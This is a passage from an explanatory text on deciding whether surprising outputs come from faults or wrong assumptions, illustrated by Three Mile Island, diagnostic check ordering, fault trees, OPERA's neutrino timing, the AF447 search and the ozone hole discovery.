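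Large adjustments were in the right direction more often than small ones. When manufacturers raised a forecast by a lot, sales exceeded the software's number 74% of the time, compared with 55% for small increases. Fildes and colleagues think this is because people make big changes when they have reliable information. But staff often gave useful information too much weight, and the adjusted forecasts became more biased as the adjustments grew.

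Lowering a forecast isn't necessarily safe in a hospital. People in sales want high sales, but a bed manager may want a quiet weekend, so optimism would lead her to lower the number. An adjustment towards the result she would prefer therefore needs a reason that a colleague can check, such as a ward count. Pressure from others can also bias a forecast. In an earlier study that the 2006 paper cites, 92% of forecasters at a multinational thought that organisational politics influenced their forecasts.

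A very simple forecast is also a useful check on both numbers. At the retailer, assuming that sales would match the latest period was more accurate on average than either the software's forecasts or the staff's. Where that is true, finding a better method matters more than choosing between the software's number and the manager's.

### Disbelieved readings at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, staff at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania doubted temperature readings that pointed to a badly overheated reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Investigation into Information Flow During the Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) uses plant data, notes and interviews to reconstruct what they knew.

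At about 4 a.m. the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to release pressure and then failed to close. The control room showed it as closed because the indicator sensed the electrical command to the valve rather than the valve's position. Reactor coolant escaped for more than two hours before an operator shut off the leak.

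The operators had trained for leaks that lower both the reactor's pressure and the water level in the pressuriser, the tank that regulates that pressure. This time the pressure fell while the level rose off the scale. They worried that the system would fill completely with water, so they cut back the emergency water supply and drained more water out. The pressuriser did contain a lot of water, but they wrongly assumed that the reactor did too. Repairing the level gauge could not have fixed this error in their understanding of the system.

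By 5:41 a.m. the operators had stopped all the main coolant pumps, which were vibrating as more steam mixed with the water. The remaining water boiled down below the top of the fuel. Within half an hour, the temperature in one pipe leaving the reactor had passed 620°F (327°C), the limit of the control-room display. At that temperature, water stays liquid only if the pressure is at least 1,787 pounds per square inch. The pressure was about 700, so the pipe contained superheated steam, whose extra heat came from exposed fuel.

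Between 8 and 9 a.m., technicians measured 729°F (387°C) directly from the wires of a sensor in that pipe. Staff did not believe the reading at first because it was so high and outside the instrument's calibrated range. The station manager also asked for a check of the thermocouples, the temperature sensors inside the reactor, whose readings were off the scale. Technicians measured temperatures from 80°F to 2,620°F (27°C to 1,438°C).

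There were some reasons to distrust the thermocouple readings. A reading of 80°F could hardly be right when the pipes leaving the reactor were above 700°F. A memo to a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes how damaged thermocouples could read too high, and notes that a few of the voltages were far above any in the standard tables. But according to a technical note in the commission's files, a thermocouple that had lost its calibration would probably read too low, and the cluster of high readings should not be disregarded.

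Late that afternoon, the plant's owner still believed that water covered the fuel. If that had been true, 2,620°F would have been impossible and a broken sensor would have been the obvious explanation. That this belief contributed to the early disbelief is an inference, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives only the size of the readings and the calibrated range as reasons. At 4:10 p.m. a supervisor told the commission that the plant's computer was printing question marks instead of reactor temperatures, which he said indicated a malfunction. He did not mention that it also printed question marks when a temperature was too high for the software's range.

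George Kunder, one of the senior staff, was less confident. After an attempt to restart a pump failed at 8:09 a.m., he concluded that the pump was spinning in steam, and he worried that the fuel might be uncovered. He later recalled no specific conversation about this worry. The investigators doubted that staff with this training could have worked out the extent of the damage, but thought they should have gone back to the other readings because of the signs of superheated steam.

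Acting on the temperatures would have meant keeping the leak closed and pumping water in at full rate, as if the reactor were short of water. If the sensors were wrong, staff risked overfilling the system and losing the cushion of steam that helps control its pressure. If the sensors were right, doing nothing would let the fuel keep overheating. Suppose, for illustration, that the second loss was 99 times as bad as the first. The threshold would then be 0.99, and staff should have added water even if they were 98% sure the sensors were broken.

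Believing the readings at 8 or 9 a.m. would not have saved the whole core, because the fuel had already been exposed for some time. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1985) reported that later studies of rubble from the core showed that temperatures had reached about 5,100°F (2,800°C) and that some fuel had melted. Staff did act on part of the evidence at 9:15, when, convinced that there was steam in the pipes, they raised the pressure and ordered more water into the system. The company could also, with little effort, have usefully told the state government that staff were unsure whether the reactor was getting enough cooling, but the investigators found that it did not.

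The most valuable action that morning did not require a correct diagnosis. Shortly after 6:15, operators saw that the relief valve's outlet was 35°F hotter than another valve's. They thought the relief valve was leaking slightly, so they closed a second valve in the same line. This stopped the loss of coolant, although they had badly underestimated the leak. Closing the second valve was easy to do and to reverse, and an operator did reopen it later that day. Operators could have closed it just as easily in the first few minutes, when the reactor still had most of its water.

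### When most alarms are false

Some of the warning signs at Three Mile Island were familiar enough to look ordinary. By 6 a.m., a safety disc on the tank collecting the escaping coolant had burst, and there was water on the floor. Neither surprised the managers on a conference call, because both had happened before.

That reasoning is often sound, because a warning that has usually been false is probably false the next time too. The sepsis alerts produced roughly 24 false alerts for every true one, so p is 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96. By the threshold rule, a nurse should still respond if missing a true case is more than 24 times as bad as making a needless check. That is probably so when the check is a brief look at a patient who may have a life-threatening illness. But if each check takes five minutes, she spends about two hours for every true alert, and the harm from following the alerts includes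 whatever care her other patients miss in that time.

False alarms also make later alarms harder to act on. People rely less on a system they have seen fail, and if the invented hospital calls in nurses for nothing, fewer may agree to come next time. Adding 20 to the loss from following a wrong forecast to account for the nurses' reluctance would lower the threshold from 0.75 to about 0.67.

Now suppose that the same hospital has investigated 20 surprisingly high forecasts and traced 18 of them to duplicate entries, while the other two were correct. These are its total losses under three policies:

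- Opening the beds every time would have lost 18 × 40 = 720.
- Ignoring every forecast would have lost 2 × 120 = 240.
- Checking for duplicates first, at a cost of 2 each time, would have lost 40 if the check was always right. If it had led staff to dismiss one of the two correct forecasts, the total would have been 160.

The record justifies refusing to open beds based on the forecast alone, but not skipping the check, which takes little effort because everyone knows what to look for.

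Dismissal is dangerous because it nearly always appears to work. A manager who ignores every high forecast in this example is right nine times out of ten, so her experience gives her little reason to stop. That rate may also change without her noticing. If she fixes the duplicates or a flu outbreak begins, a much larger share of high forecasts will be correct, but she will find out only by checking them or by running out of beds.

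Her records can make this worse. If she dismisses a forecast without checking and writes "duplicates again", the count rises to 19 out of 21 and the next dismissal looks better supported, although she has no new evidence. She should write "not checked" and leave that forecast out of the count until someone compares it with the number of patients who actually came.

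## Ordering the checks, and why data and configuration come first

Looking for duplicates first made sense in that hospital because the check took little effort and duplicates were the usual cause. Investigators can order the remaining checks the same way, by how likely each cause is and how much effort it takes to check.

Analysts usually check the input data first, then the settings and code, and the assumptions last. Peng (2021), in *Thinking About Failure in Data Analysis*, lists possible causes in much the same order: an error in the dataset, a mistake in preparing it, a misunderstanding of the methods or software and, finally, a misunderstanding of the science. There is a good reason for this order, although it is sometimes also a way of protecting the theory.

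### Probability divided by cost

The reasoning comes from research on repairing machines. In *Troubleshooting under Uncertainty*, Heckerman, Breese and Rommelse (1994) developed a method at Microsoft for fixing printers, photocopiers, cars and gas turbines at the lowest average cost. They followed it with a journal article, *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting* (1995). In the simplest case, exactly one thing is wrong, every check gives a definite answer, and no check changes the cost of another. The troubleshooter should then divide the probability of each cause by the cost of checking it, and start with the cause that has the highest result.

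Suppose that the staff of the invented hospital are sure the forecast of 130 beds is wrong. Their estimates are as invented as the hospital:

| Where the cause may lie | Probability | Hours to check | Probability per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input data | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Configuration | 0.30 | 2 | 0.15 |
| Code | 0.12 | 6 | 0.02 |
| Assumptions | 0.08 | 80 | 0.001 |

The staff stop when they find the cause, so they reach each check only if the earlier ones found nothing. They always check the data, but they get to the configuration in 50% of cases, the code in 20% and the assumptions in 8%. The average search takes

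1 + (0.50 × 2) + (0.20 × 6) + (0.08 × 80) = 9.6 hours.

In the reverse order, it takes

80 + (0.92 × 6) + (0.80 × 2) + (0.50 × 1) = about 87.6 hours.

Nearly all of the difference comes from spending 80 hours on the assumptions every time instead of 8 times in 100.

To see why the rule works, compare two neighbouring checks. If the staff check the data before the configuration, they waste an hour whenever the configuration is to blame, which costs 0.30 × 1 = 0.3 hours on average. The other way round, they waste two hours whenever the data are to blame, or 0.50 × 2 = 1 hour on average. In general, it is cheaper to check A before B if

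probability of B × cost of A < probability of A × cost of B,

which is the same as saying that A has the higher probability per unit of cost. If a list is not in descending order, it contains two neighbours that would be cheaper the other way round. Swapping such pairs until none remain gives the cheapest order.

*A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis* (Kalagnanam and Henrion, 2013, written in 1988) proved the rule this way and compared it with the habits of motorcycle mechanics. Two mechanics gave the order in which they would check the possible causes of five engine problems, and estimated how likely each cause was and how long it took to check. When an engine idled badly, one mechanic would check the idle speed first, then look for a clogged jet, and then for an air leak. By his own estimates, an air leak was the cause 53% of the time and took 15 minutes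 to check. The rule put it first and cut the average search from 50 minutes to 32. Across both mechanics and all five problems, the average saving was 14%.

Kalagnanam and Henrion calculated these savings from the mechanics' estimates and did not time any repairs. The rule still did better when they allowed for estimates that were off by a factor of up to about 2.5. But the mechanics disagreed on which causes were most likely, perhaps because dealerships see newer motorcycles than other garages do. Similarly, an analyst who has spent years cleaning bad files may overestimate how often the file is the cause.

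One mechanic agreed that the new order was better. The other rejected it because he preferred to follow the chain of causes through the engine. His method may be slower on average, but it doesn't require probabilities.

### What the rule leaves out

The hospital's figures apply only if 130 is wrong, which nobody knows yet. Suppose the staff think there is a 25% chance that it is right, and that they could find out in half an hour by counting patients and phoning the emergency department. That check has a probability per hour of 0.25 ÷ 0.5 = 0.5. The figure for a data fault falls to three-quarters of its earlier value, or 0.375 per hour, so the staff should do the count before they open the admissions file.

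Checks can also miss faults. If the one-hour data check finds only 60% of data faults, it will miss a data fault in 20% of all searches and come back clean in 70%. After a clean result, the probability that the data are still wrong is 0.20 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.29. Once the staff have ruled out the configuration, the data are still the most likely source of the fault, at 50%, compared with 30% for the code and 20% for the assumptions. A second data check by a different method would then come before reading the code. Each further check can look reasonable in this way, and the staff keep postponing their check of the assumptions.

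Checking data and code is not always quick, either. Peng (2026), in *Beyond Reproducible Research*, recounts how Baggerly and colleagues spent more than 1,500 hours trying to reproduce one computational biology study. They found numerous computational problems and concluded that all of the paper's statements about its data were false. The hospital's one-hour data check is plausible only if someone has kept its files in good order.

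The rule counts only the time spent searching, so its most serious omission is the harm from a wrong assumption that nobody reviews. If the staff allow one eight-hour day for each surprising forecast, they will run out of time while reading the code. In 100 searches they would miss all eight cases of a wrong assumption, and those errors would affect later forecasts. The full review takes one analyst two weeks, which should cost much less than the £40,000 the hospital loses each time it opens 40 unneeded beds. The review is therefore worth doing once the quicker checks have failed to explain the forecast.

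The staff could also hand the problem to someone who is certain to solve it, an option Heckerman and colleagues allow a troubleshooter, as a mechanic on a runway might replace a faulty jet engine and send it to the workshop. Suppose an outside specialist could always find the cause of a wrong forecast for the equivalent of 20 hours' work. The probability that she finds the cause, per hour of work, is 1 ÷ 20 = 0.05. After clean checks of the data and configuration, there is a 60% chance that the code is to blame, or 0.10 per hour. This is higher than the specialist's 0.05, so the staff should read the code themselves. If the code is clean too, reviewing the assumptions offers only 1 ÷ 80 = 0.0125 per hour, so they should call the specialist.

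### When the model is the first suspect

*Bayesian Workflow* (2020), a guide to statistical modelling by Gelman and colleagues, seems to contradict the usual order of checks. It holds that computational failures often, though not always, come from a problem with the model. In its example, an astronomer fits an ellipse to ten observations of a planet. If the planet moves in an ellipse, almost any method will work. If something has knocked it off course, different subsets of the observations give very different ellipses, and the software struggles to settle on one. A faster computer would not help, because no ellipse fits the observations.

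The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Gelman and colleagues are writing about computations that fail or run slowly, whereas the hospital's software ran smoothly and produced a surprising number. They also count coding errors among the problems with a model, so part of their advice amounts to checking the code. A statistician can often try a simpler model in minutes, and when a model is likely to be wrong and quick to test, ranking checks by probability divided by time would also put it first.

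One of their quick tests is to run the analysis on fake data with a known answer. If the program can't recover that answer from data that meet all its assumptions, it is unlikely to work on real data. Even if it can, the assumptions may be false in the real world, so the analyst can then make fake data that break one of them. In one simulation in *Bayesian Workflow*, a treatment raises students' exam scores by 10 points, and weaker students are more likely to receive it. The analysis assumes that final scores rise in a straight line with earlier ones. It estimates a gain of 9.7 points when that is true but 7.3 when the relationship is curved, even though the code has no bug and every score is accurate.

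The invented hospital could try something similar. Suppose that 18 fake patients arrive on each day from Monday to Wednesday, 26 arrive on Thursday and 26 on Friday, and everyone stays five days. On Friday, the fake hospital holds

(3 × 18) + (2 × 26) = 106 patients,

but multiplying the latest rate by the average stay gives 26 × 5 = 130. The formula is 24 beds too high because it assumes steady arrivals. The staff can then look at whether real admissions have jumped recently.

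This kind of test changes the best order. Suppose it takes an hour and finds half of all wrong assumptions. The 0.08 in the table splits into 0.04 that the quick test would find and 0.04 that needs the 80-hour review. The quick test offers 0.04 per hour, twice as much as reading the code, so it moves ahead of the code:

1 + (0.50 × 2) + (0.20 × 1) + (0.16 × 6) + (0.04 × 80) = about 6.4 hours.

The average search is now more than three hours shorter. Nearly all of the saving comes from adding a quick test, because running it after reading the code would make the average search only about seven minutes longer. But staff are more likely to run the test if it comes before six hours of reading code.

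### Tracing the number backwards

Knowing that the data come first doesn't tell anyone which part of the data to look at. *Diagnosing Data Analytic Problems in the Classroom* (2021), by Peng and colleagues, gives a five-step procedure for this. Applied to the hospital, it looks like this:

1. State the surprise exactly. Friday's forecast for Monday was 130 beds, and the manager had written down a range of 80 to 100.
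2. Reconstruct the steps that produced it. The software counted admissions, calculated the average stay, multiplied the two and displayed the result.
3. Work back from the result, listing what could have gone wrong at each step and how likely it is.
4. Stop following a line of causes when it leads outside the system or is no longer worth pursuing.
5. Summarise the possible causes that remain.

Peng and colleagues' students practised on a short example. An analyst takes the logarithms of some air pollution readings and averages them, and the software returns "NaN", meaning "not a number". The display and the averaging are unlikely to be at fault, so the students worked back to the logarithms. A negative number has no ordinary logarithm, so the next question was how a pollution reading could be negative. A few students knew that some datasets use −99 to mark a missing reading. The analyst could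 confirm that explanation in seconds by searching the file for −99.

A fault tree sets out the same reasoning as a diagram. Engineers have long used fault trees in aviation and nuclear power, and Peng and Parker suggest them for data analysis too. The surprise goes at the top, with its possible causes below it, then the causes of those causes, down to the level where nobody can investigate further. An OR gate means that any one of the causes below it is enough. An AND gate means that all of them have to occur together. Here is a small tree for the hospital, written as a list:

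- The admissions figure is too high (18 a day would give 90 beds), because
  - the file lists patients twice AND the software's duplicate filter is off, OR
  - the software is linked to last winter's file.
- OR the average stay is too long (about 3.5 days would give 90 beds), because
  - some discharge dates are missing AND the software treats those patients as still in hospital.
- OR both figures are right, but multiplying them is the wrong calculation, because
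  - arrivals or stays have not been steady.

The figures in brackets show how large an error each line of causes would need to explain the whole surprise. The AND gates matter because it is easy to mistake one necessary condition for a complete cause. For example, a clerk who finds duplicates in the file hasn't explained the surprise if the filter was on and removed them.

A minimal cut set is a combination of faults that is just enough to cause a failure. In this tree, duplicates and a switched-off filter together form one. Engineers usually use minimal cut sets to work out what could go wrong, but *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) shows how they can also help explain why a particular failure happened.

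A tree contains only the causes that somebody thought of. Peng and colleagues told their students to focus on how the software produced the result, not on how anyone had arrived at the expectation. This made sense in a class with mixed backgrounds, but the fourth step also limits the search to the system itself, and assumptions about how patients come and go may lie outside it. The staff need to add the third main line of the hospital's tree deliberately, because working back through the software won't necessarily lead them to it.

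### How novices and experts search

Experience mainly seems to help people think of more causes. Peng and Hicks (2024), in *Modeling Data Analytic Iteration With Probabilistic Outcome Sets*, imagine two analysts who expect a line to slope upwards and find that it slopes down. The experienced analyst knows that a few extreme values can cause this and looks for them. The novice may not know that, and may attribute the result to chance. Peng and Hicks note that it may not be clear which analyst is right.

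In the classroom exercise, most students suspected the data or the statistical model. Some more experienced students suspected human error, such as a mislabelled column. In the group discussions, every student had thought of at least one cause that the rest of the group had missed. Students who worked backwards from the result tended to list fewer causes than those who started from general principles, but some causes on the longer lists were vague. The class was small and had no formal assessment, so this is weak evidence about which approach is better. Pooling lists has firmer support. Peng and colleagues cite a study in which combining the work of four or five software developers doubled the number of problems found.

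Ríos, Pollard and colleagues, in *Pathways to proposing causes for unexpected experimental results*, watched ten physics students try to correct the output of an amplifier circuit. The circuit wasn't broken, but the researchers had set it to run beyond the limits of its amplifier chip, where the students' simple formula for its output no longer held. The students often noticed quickly that the output was wrong, but then changed the settings repeatedly before proposing any cause.

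Changing a setting to see what happens can be a sensible way to learn. One student varied the frequency step by step and worked out that the circuit weakened fast signals. The 1996 paper *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting: A Framework for Repair and Experiment* (Breese and Heckerman, 2013) extended the rules for ordering checks to cover such changes to a device's configuration. But another student lowered the frequency, saw the noise lessen a little, and wrongly blamed the cables because that explanation fitted what he already knew. Cables can distort very fast signals, but Ríos and colleagues say the effect was negligible in this circuit.

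People who work with forecasts are more likely to make this mistake than people who repair printers. Heckerman and colleagues' procedure ends when the device works, and a printer that prints is plainly working. A forecast that has fallen from 130 to 92 matches what the manager expected but may still be wrong, since she could get the same result by deleting "suspicious" admissions until the number looked right. She can test a repair better by checking whether the corrected software also reproduces something she did not adjust it to match, such as last month's ward counts.

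### Stopping at the first fault found

Finding a real fault can also end a search too early. Suppose the clerk finds that the admissions file lists one patient a day twice and the filter failed to remove the duplicates. Correcting this lowers the forecast to 25 × 5 = 125 beds, still 25 above the top of the manager's range. The file would have to list eight patients a day twice to explain all 40 extra beds. If the clerk reports "duplicates found and removed" without running the forecast again, the managers may think the problem is solved.

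The simple rule encourages this because it assumes a single cause, so finding one fault ends the search. When there may be several faults, Heckerman and colleagues recommend recalculating the probabilities after each repair and continuing until the device works. For a forecast, the staff should also record how much of the surprise each fault explains. In this case they would write "5 of 40 beds" and keep checking.

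Another way to stop too early is to name a specific cause when the evidence supports only a general one. In an example from *JFTA-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models troubleshoot with fault trees, a user reported that a generator sounded unusual. The model still had to distinguish between faults in the stator winding, rotor and excitation system, but it settled on the rotor without asking anything more. A manager makes a similar mistake when she learns that the admissions figure is too high and writes "duplicates" as the cause without opening the file.

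### Turning expectations into checks

Experienced analysts keep many of these checks in their heads, where nobody else can use them. Zhang and Peng (2026), in *Inside Out*, propose writing them down as analysis validation checks, which are statements about the data that a computer can mark true or false. These checks test whether the data have the features that a particular analysis needs to give the expected result, whereas an ordinary data-quality check might test whether a column contains only numbers.

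The analyst starts with the range of results she expects. She lists features of the data that could push the result outside that range and turns each into a check with a cut-off. Then she simulates many datasets like her own, runs the analysis and the checks on each, and uses a statistical method to find the combination of failed checks that best predicts a surprising result.

Zhang and Peng's first example is a study in which people record their steps for 30 days. The analyst expects a person's average to be between 8,500 and 9,500 steps a day, and writes three checks. Roughly speaking, they fail if

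- more than 40% of days are above 10,000 steps,
- more than 40% of days are below 8,000 steps, or
- the standard deviation, a measure of how much the days vary, is above 2,500 steps.

In 300 simulated periods, the best rule predicted a surprising average when either of the first two checks failed and the third did not. The third condition matters because high and low days can cancel out. If a person walks 12,000 steps on 13 days, 6,000 on 13 days and 9,000 on 4 days, both of the first two checks fail, but the average is exactly 9,000. The large variation is a sign of this cancellation.

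The rule had a precision of 0.861 and a recall of 0.431, so for every 100 periods with a surprising average, it would catch 43, miss 57 and wrongly flag about 7 others. Someone with nine days of 6,000 steps, two of 12,000 and the rest at 9,000 would average 8,300 and pass all three checks. Passing is therefore weak evidence that the result will be as expected.

The second example used real data on air pollution and deaths. Zhang and Peng built a rule from simulations based on New York and applied it to 40 large US cities, including New York. In eight cities, the estimated effect of pollution on daily deaths was negative, which put it outside the expected range. The rule flagged seven of these eight, plus seven cities whose estimates were within the range. Its recall was 88%, but its precision fell from 88% in the simulations to 50%, which suggests that the simulated data did not resemble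 the cities other than New York closely enough.

The rule also predicted surprises better than it explained them. Its main check was whether there tended to be fewer deaths on days with more pollution, which comes close to restating the surprising result. Zhang and Peng add that the negative estimates were not necessarily wrong, since other studies had found them too, and that the expected range may need revising.

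Analysts can build such checks into the program. In *Beyond Reproducible Research*, Peng shows how to define a column with "no missing values" so that the software will not load one containing −99. The analyst with the NaN result would have found the problem before taking any logarithms. Readers can also see from the definition what the analyst assumed about the data.

These checks compare the data with what an analysis requires, so they can all pass even when the analysis itself is unsuitable. Peng gives the example of an architect who designs a house without a roof because the client asked for it that way. The builders follow the plans perfectly, and the inside gets wet when it rains. An inspector who compared the house with the plans would find nothing wrong.

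For the invented hospital, a programmer could write checks that no patient appears twice, that the file is up to date, and that the average stay is between four and six days. The forecast of 130 could pass all three even if the formula is wrong for a hospital where arrivals have just jumped. Someone could add a check that this week's admissions are within 10% of last week's, but only after noticing that the formula depends on steady arrivals.

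## Recognising that no fault will explain the output

Suppose the staff of the invented hospital have finished their quick checks. The admissions file lists nobody twice, the software is reading this year's data, and a second programmer has found nothing wrong with the code. The forecast is still 130 beds. There will always be something else to check, so the staff need a way to decide when to question the assumptions instead.

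### What scientists do with unexpected results

The psychologist Kevin Dunbar sat in on the weekly meetings of three leading molecular biology laboratories at an American university. In *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind*, Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues (2004) analysed 12 of these meetings, which covered 165 experiments and 417 results. More than half of the results, 223, were not what the scientists had predicted. The scientists blamed the method for 196 of them, suggesting for example that the incubation temperature was wrong, and offered a theoretical explanation for the other 27.

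The scientists followed up 154 of the surprising results, using the same method, a modified one or similar control conditions in other experiments. In 84 cases the surprising result recurred. The scientists now offered 51 theoretical explanations and 33 methodological ones, so the share of methodological explanations had fallen from 88% to 39%.

These figures count the explanations scientists offered, not established causes, and nobody knows how many of the 196 experiments had really gone wrong. The 70 surprising results that didn't recur may have come from mistakes or chance, but changing the method could also have removed a real effect. The 33 methodological explanations may also have been right, because an incubator at the wrong temperature can give the same wrong result twice. The scientists may not have changed their minds about all 51 results they explained theoretically, since they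 may have explained up to 27 of them that way from the start.

In interviews, the scientists said they blamed the method first because experiments often go wrong. Fugelsang and colleagues think this habit is sensible, because someone who revised her theory after every odd result would never settle on one.

They also tested the pattern on 32 students, who judged whether a red pill made people happy. The students first read either a plausible theory, that the pill raised the level of a brain chemical linked to mood, or an implausible one, that it only stopped a bacterium from multiplying. They then saw 40 cases, in which the pill and happiness went together either strongly or weakly, and rated the pill's effect from 1 to 5 after every ten. Strong evidence raised ratings by 2.03 points more than weak evidence did when the theory was plausible, but by only 1.27 points when it was implausible.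 This difference was statistically detectable after 10, 20 and 30 cases but not after 40.

That fits the laboratory pattern, in which people discount a surprise at first and take it more seriously as it recurs. But with only 32 students, an effect of the theory could have remained after 40 cases and gone undetected. The students also had no equipment to blame and could only give a lower rating, so the experiment shows reluctance to believe surprising data, not a preference for blaming faults.

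Some scientists consider theory straight away. For *Puzzles and Peculiarities*, Trickett, Schunn and Trafton recorded two astronomers analysing data together for 53 minutes and a physicist working alone for 15. The astronomers referred back to an anomaly an average of 7.4 times before moving to a new image, compared with 1.7 times for something expected. The physicist's averages were 5.0 and 1.2. Their explanations included both real phenomena and problems with the observations. For example, the astronomers thought an odd dip in the gas velocities might be a real streaming motion, but that some hydrogen might be missing because their observations had covered too narrow a range of velocities. The study covered only three scientists and 13 anomalies, so it can't establish how common this is.

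### How far a clean check should lower the probability

The laboratory scientists were right to change their explanations as the evidence built up, and a calculation shows roughly how fast the hospital's staff should change theirs. Suppose the staff start 90% sure that a fault produced the forecast. The other 10% covers all the causes that a repair would not change: a wrong assumption, a real rise in illness, or a mistaken expectation. Suppose also that each check finds an existing fault 60% of the time and never reports one that isn't there.

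Imagine 1,000 forecasts like this one. A fault produced 900 of them and something else produced 100.

- The first check finds 540 of the faults and misses 360. It comes back clean for those 360 and for the 100 with no fault, so after a clean result the probability of a fault is 360 ÷ 460, or 78%.
- A second, different check misses 144 of the 360. The probability is now 144 ÷ 244, or 59%.
- A third misses about 58 of the 144, which gives 58 ÷ 158, or 37%.

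The same calculation is shorter with odds. The staff begin at 9 to 1 in favour of a fault, and each clean check multiplies the odds by the share of faults that it misses:

9 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.58, or 0.58 to 1.

After three clean checks, a fault is less likely than not, and another check is less likely to find one. The first check had a 54% chance of finding a fault (0.90 × 0.60), but a fourth would have only a 22% chance (0.37 × 0.60). If the staff rank their next steps by probability and effort, as they did when they ordered the checks, checking the assumptions will move up the list even if nobody has lost patience with looking for faults.

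How quickly that happens depends on the starting probability and on how good the checks are. This table gives the probability of a fault in four cases:

| Checks | Before any check | After 1 clean check | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different checks, each finding 60% of faults | 90% | 78% | 59% | 37% |
| Different checks, each finding 30% of faults | 90% | 86% | 82% | 76% |
| Different checks, each finding 60%, higher starting probability | 99% | 98% | 94% | 86% |
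| The same 60% check, repeated | 90% | 78% | 74% | 73% |

Someone who starts out 99% sure that a fault explains the output can reasonably keep searching for much longer. That confidence is fair when the alternative is that a well-tested law of physics is wrong. It's hard to justify for a bed forecast based on a formula that nobody has tested in this hospital, where a wrong assumption would be unsurprising.

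The staff can easily overestimate the 60% figure. They can measure it by planting ten known errors in a copy of the admissions file and asking a colleague to run the check without telling her where the errors are. If she finds six, 60% is a reasonable first estimate, but only for faults like the planted ones.

Setting a stopping point before the search begins also helps. A manager might write, "If three different checks are clean, or if we have found nothing by Wednesday noon, we start reviewing the assumptions." Without a rule like this, staff may keep postponing the review. One person can keep checking the code while another reviews the assumptions, because a 37% chance of a fault is still large.

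### Checks that share a weakness

The last row of the table shows the effect of repeating the same check. Suppose the staff check for repeated patient numbers. If they carelessly miss a duplicate the first time, they may catch it the second time, but this check can never find a patient whom the front desk registered under two different numbers. If 30% of faults are of a kind that the check can't detect, the probability of a fault will never fall below 73%, however often the staff repeat it.

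Physicists ran into this problem in 2011, when neutrinos sent 730 kilometres through the Earth from CERN, near Geneva, to the OPERA detector in Italy seemed to have travelled faster than light. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2011) describes a follow-up test in which CERN sent a special beam of pulses about 3 billionths of a second long. The neutrinos still seemed to arrive early. The new beam was a good test for some possible errors, such as mistakes in working out when each neutrino had set off, but the timing at the detector still depended on the same optical cable, which carried GPS time to OPERA's clock. According to *Some Considerations on Neutrinos and on the Measurement of their Velocity* (2013), a bad connection at the end of this cable delayed the signal by 73 billionths of a second, so the clock ran late and arrivals looked early. The physicists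 also found that a clock in the system that recorded the data was miscalibrated.

Separate instruments were more informative. *Uncertainties in Constraints from Pair Production on Superluminal Neutrinos* (2012) reports that ICARUS, a detector in the same underground laboratory, timed seven neutrinos at speeds compatible with that of light. Physicists could also check OPERA's clock directly against that of another detector, LVD, because a few cosmic-ray particles passed through both detectors. The two clocks had been out of step by about 73 billionths of a second from mid-2008 until the end of 2011, when physicists found and fixed the connection. Only about two usable particles arrived each week, so the comparison took months.

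The OPERA physicists were right to keep looking for a fault. If they had started 99.9% sure that there was one, and each check could detect 60% of faults, eight different checks would have had to find nothing before the probability of a fault fell below half. Repeating the measurement with the same cable gave much weaker evidence against a fault than one such check would have.

A check may also find no fault because the check itself has failed. In June 2009, an Air France airliner crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. Searchers on ships listened for 31 days for the beacons on its two flight recorders and heard nothing. Later searches concentrated on other parts of the ocean floor, but the wreck was in an area that the ships had covered thoroughly.

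In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) reassessed the failed searches. They put the chance that a beacon had survived the crash at 80%, and the chance of hearing a working beacon within range at 90%. The ships therefore had a 92% chance of hearing at least one of the two beacons if each survived or failed independently, but only a 72% chance if both survived or failed together. Silence should have cut the odds that the wreck was in the area by a factor of about 13 in the first case, but by less than 4 in the second.

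They settled on 77%, and because they still doubted the beacons, they also made a map that assumed neither had worked. The wreck was in a high-probability part of that map. When the search resumed in 2011, searchers found the wreck in a week. Investigators later connected one of the beacons to a fully charged battery, and it produced no signal. A published comment, *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014), points out that nobody would have found the wreck if the searchers had treated the area as ruled out.

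The sonar crews had better evidence that their equipment worked, since they could detect objects as small as oil drums on the sea floor. Planted errors give hospital staff the same kind of evidence. A script that reports "no duplicates" may have opened an empty file, and staff will discover the problem when it misses a duplicate they planted.

### Low ozone over Antarctica

Between 1983 and 1985, scientists at NASA had to decide whether some very low ozone readings came from a fault. Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light. Scientists measure it in Dobson units, each equal to a layer of ozone a hundredth of a millimetre thick at standard temperature and pressure. Models predicted that industrial gases called chlorofluorocarbons would reduce total ozone by only about 1% a decade, and that the first clear change would appear about 40 kilometres up.

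Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, give an insider's account of what followed. NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite measured ultraviolet light scattered back from the atmosphere, and software converted it into ozone amounts. The conversion is unstable unless the software starts from standard profiles of how ozone typically varies with height. NASA had built 21 of these from earlier measurements, with total ozone ranging from 200 to 650 Dobson units. The software couldn't reliably process readings far outside that range, so it flagged them.

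Processing ran about nine months behind the satellite, so the team reached the data for September and October 1983 in June 1984. The software flagged many readings over Antarctica as too low. The team first suspected a fault in the satellite or its instruments, which was reasonable because the satellite was well past its planned life of one year and contamination had degraded both ozone instruments soon after launch. But they quickly ruled this out. Gavin Schmidt's *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017) notes that readings away from the polar region were normal. A failing sensor would probably have affected those too.

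Next they compared the readings with those from a ground station at the South Pole, which they had long used to check satellite data. The station reported normal values, around 300 Dobson units where the satellite showed less than 180. But the station's readings were wrong because someone had taken them at the wrong wavelengths, and its scientists later withdrew them. For several months, the best available check pointed to a fault in a satellite that was working properly. The calculation above assumed that checks never raise false alarms like this one.

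In October 1984 the South Pole station sent new readings directly to NASA, and these confirmed the low values. The team submitted a conference abstract about them that December. In May 1985, before the conference, Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey published their own discovery of a large springtime loss of ozone above Halley Bay.

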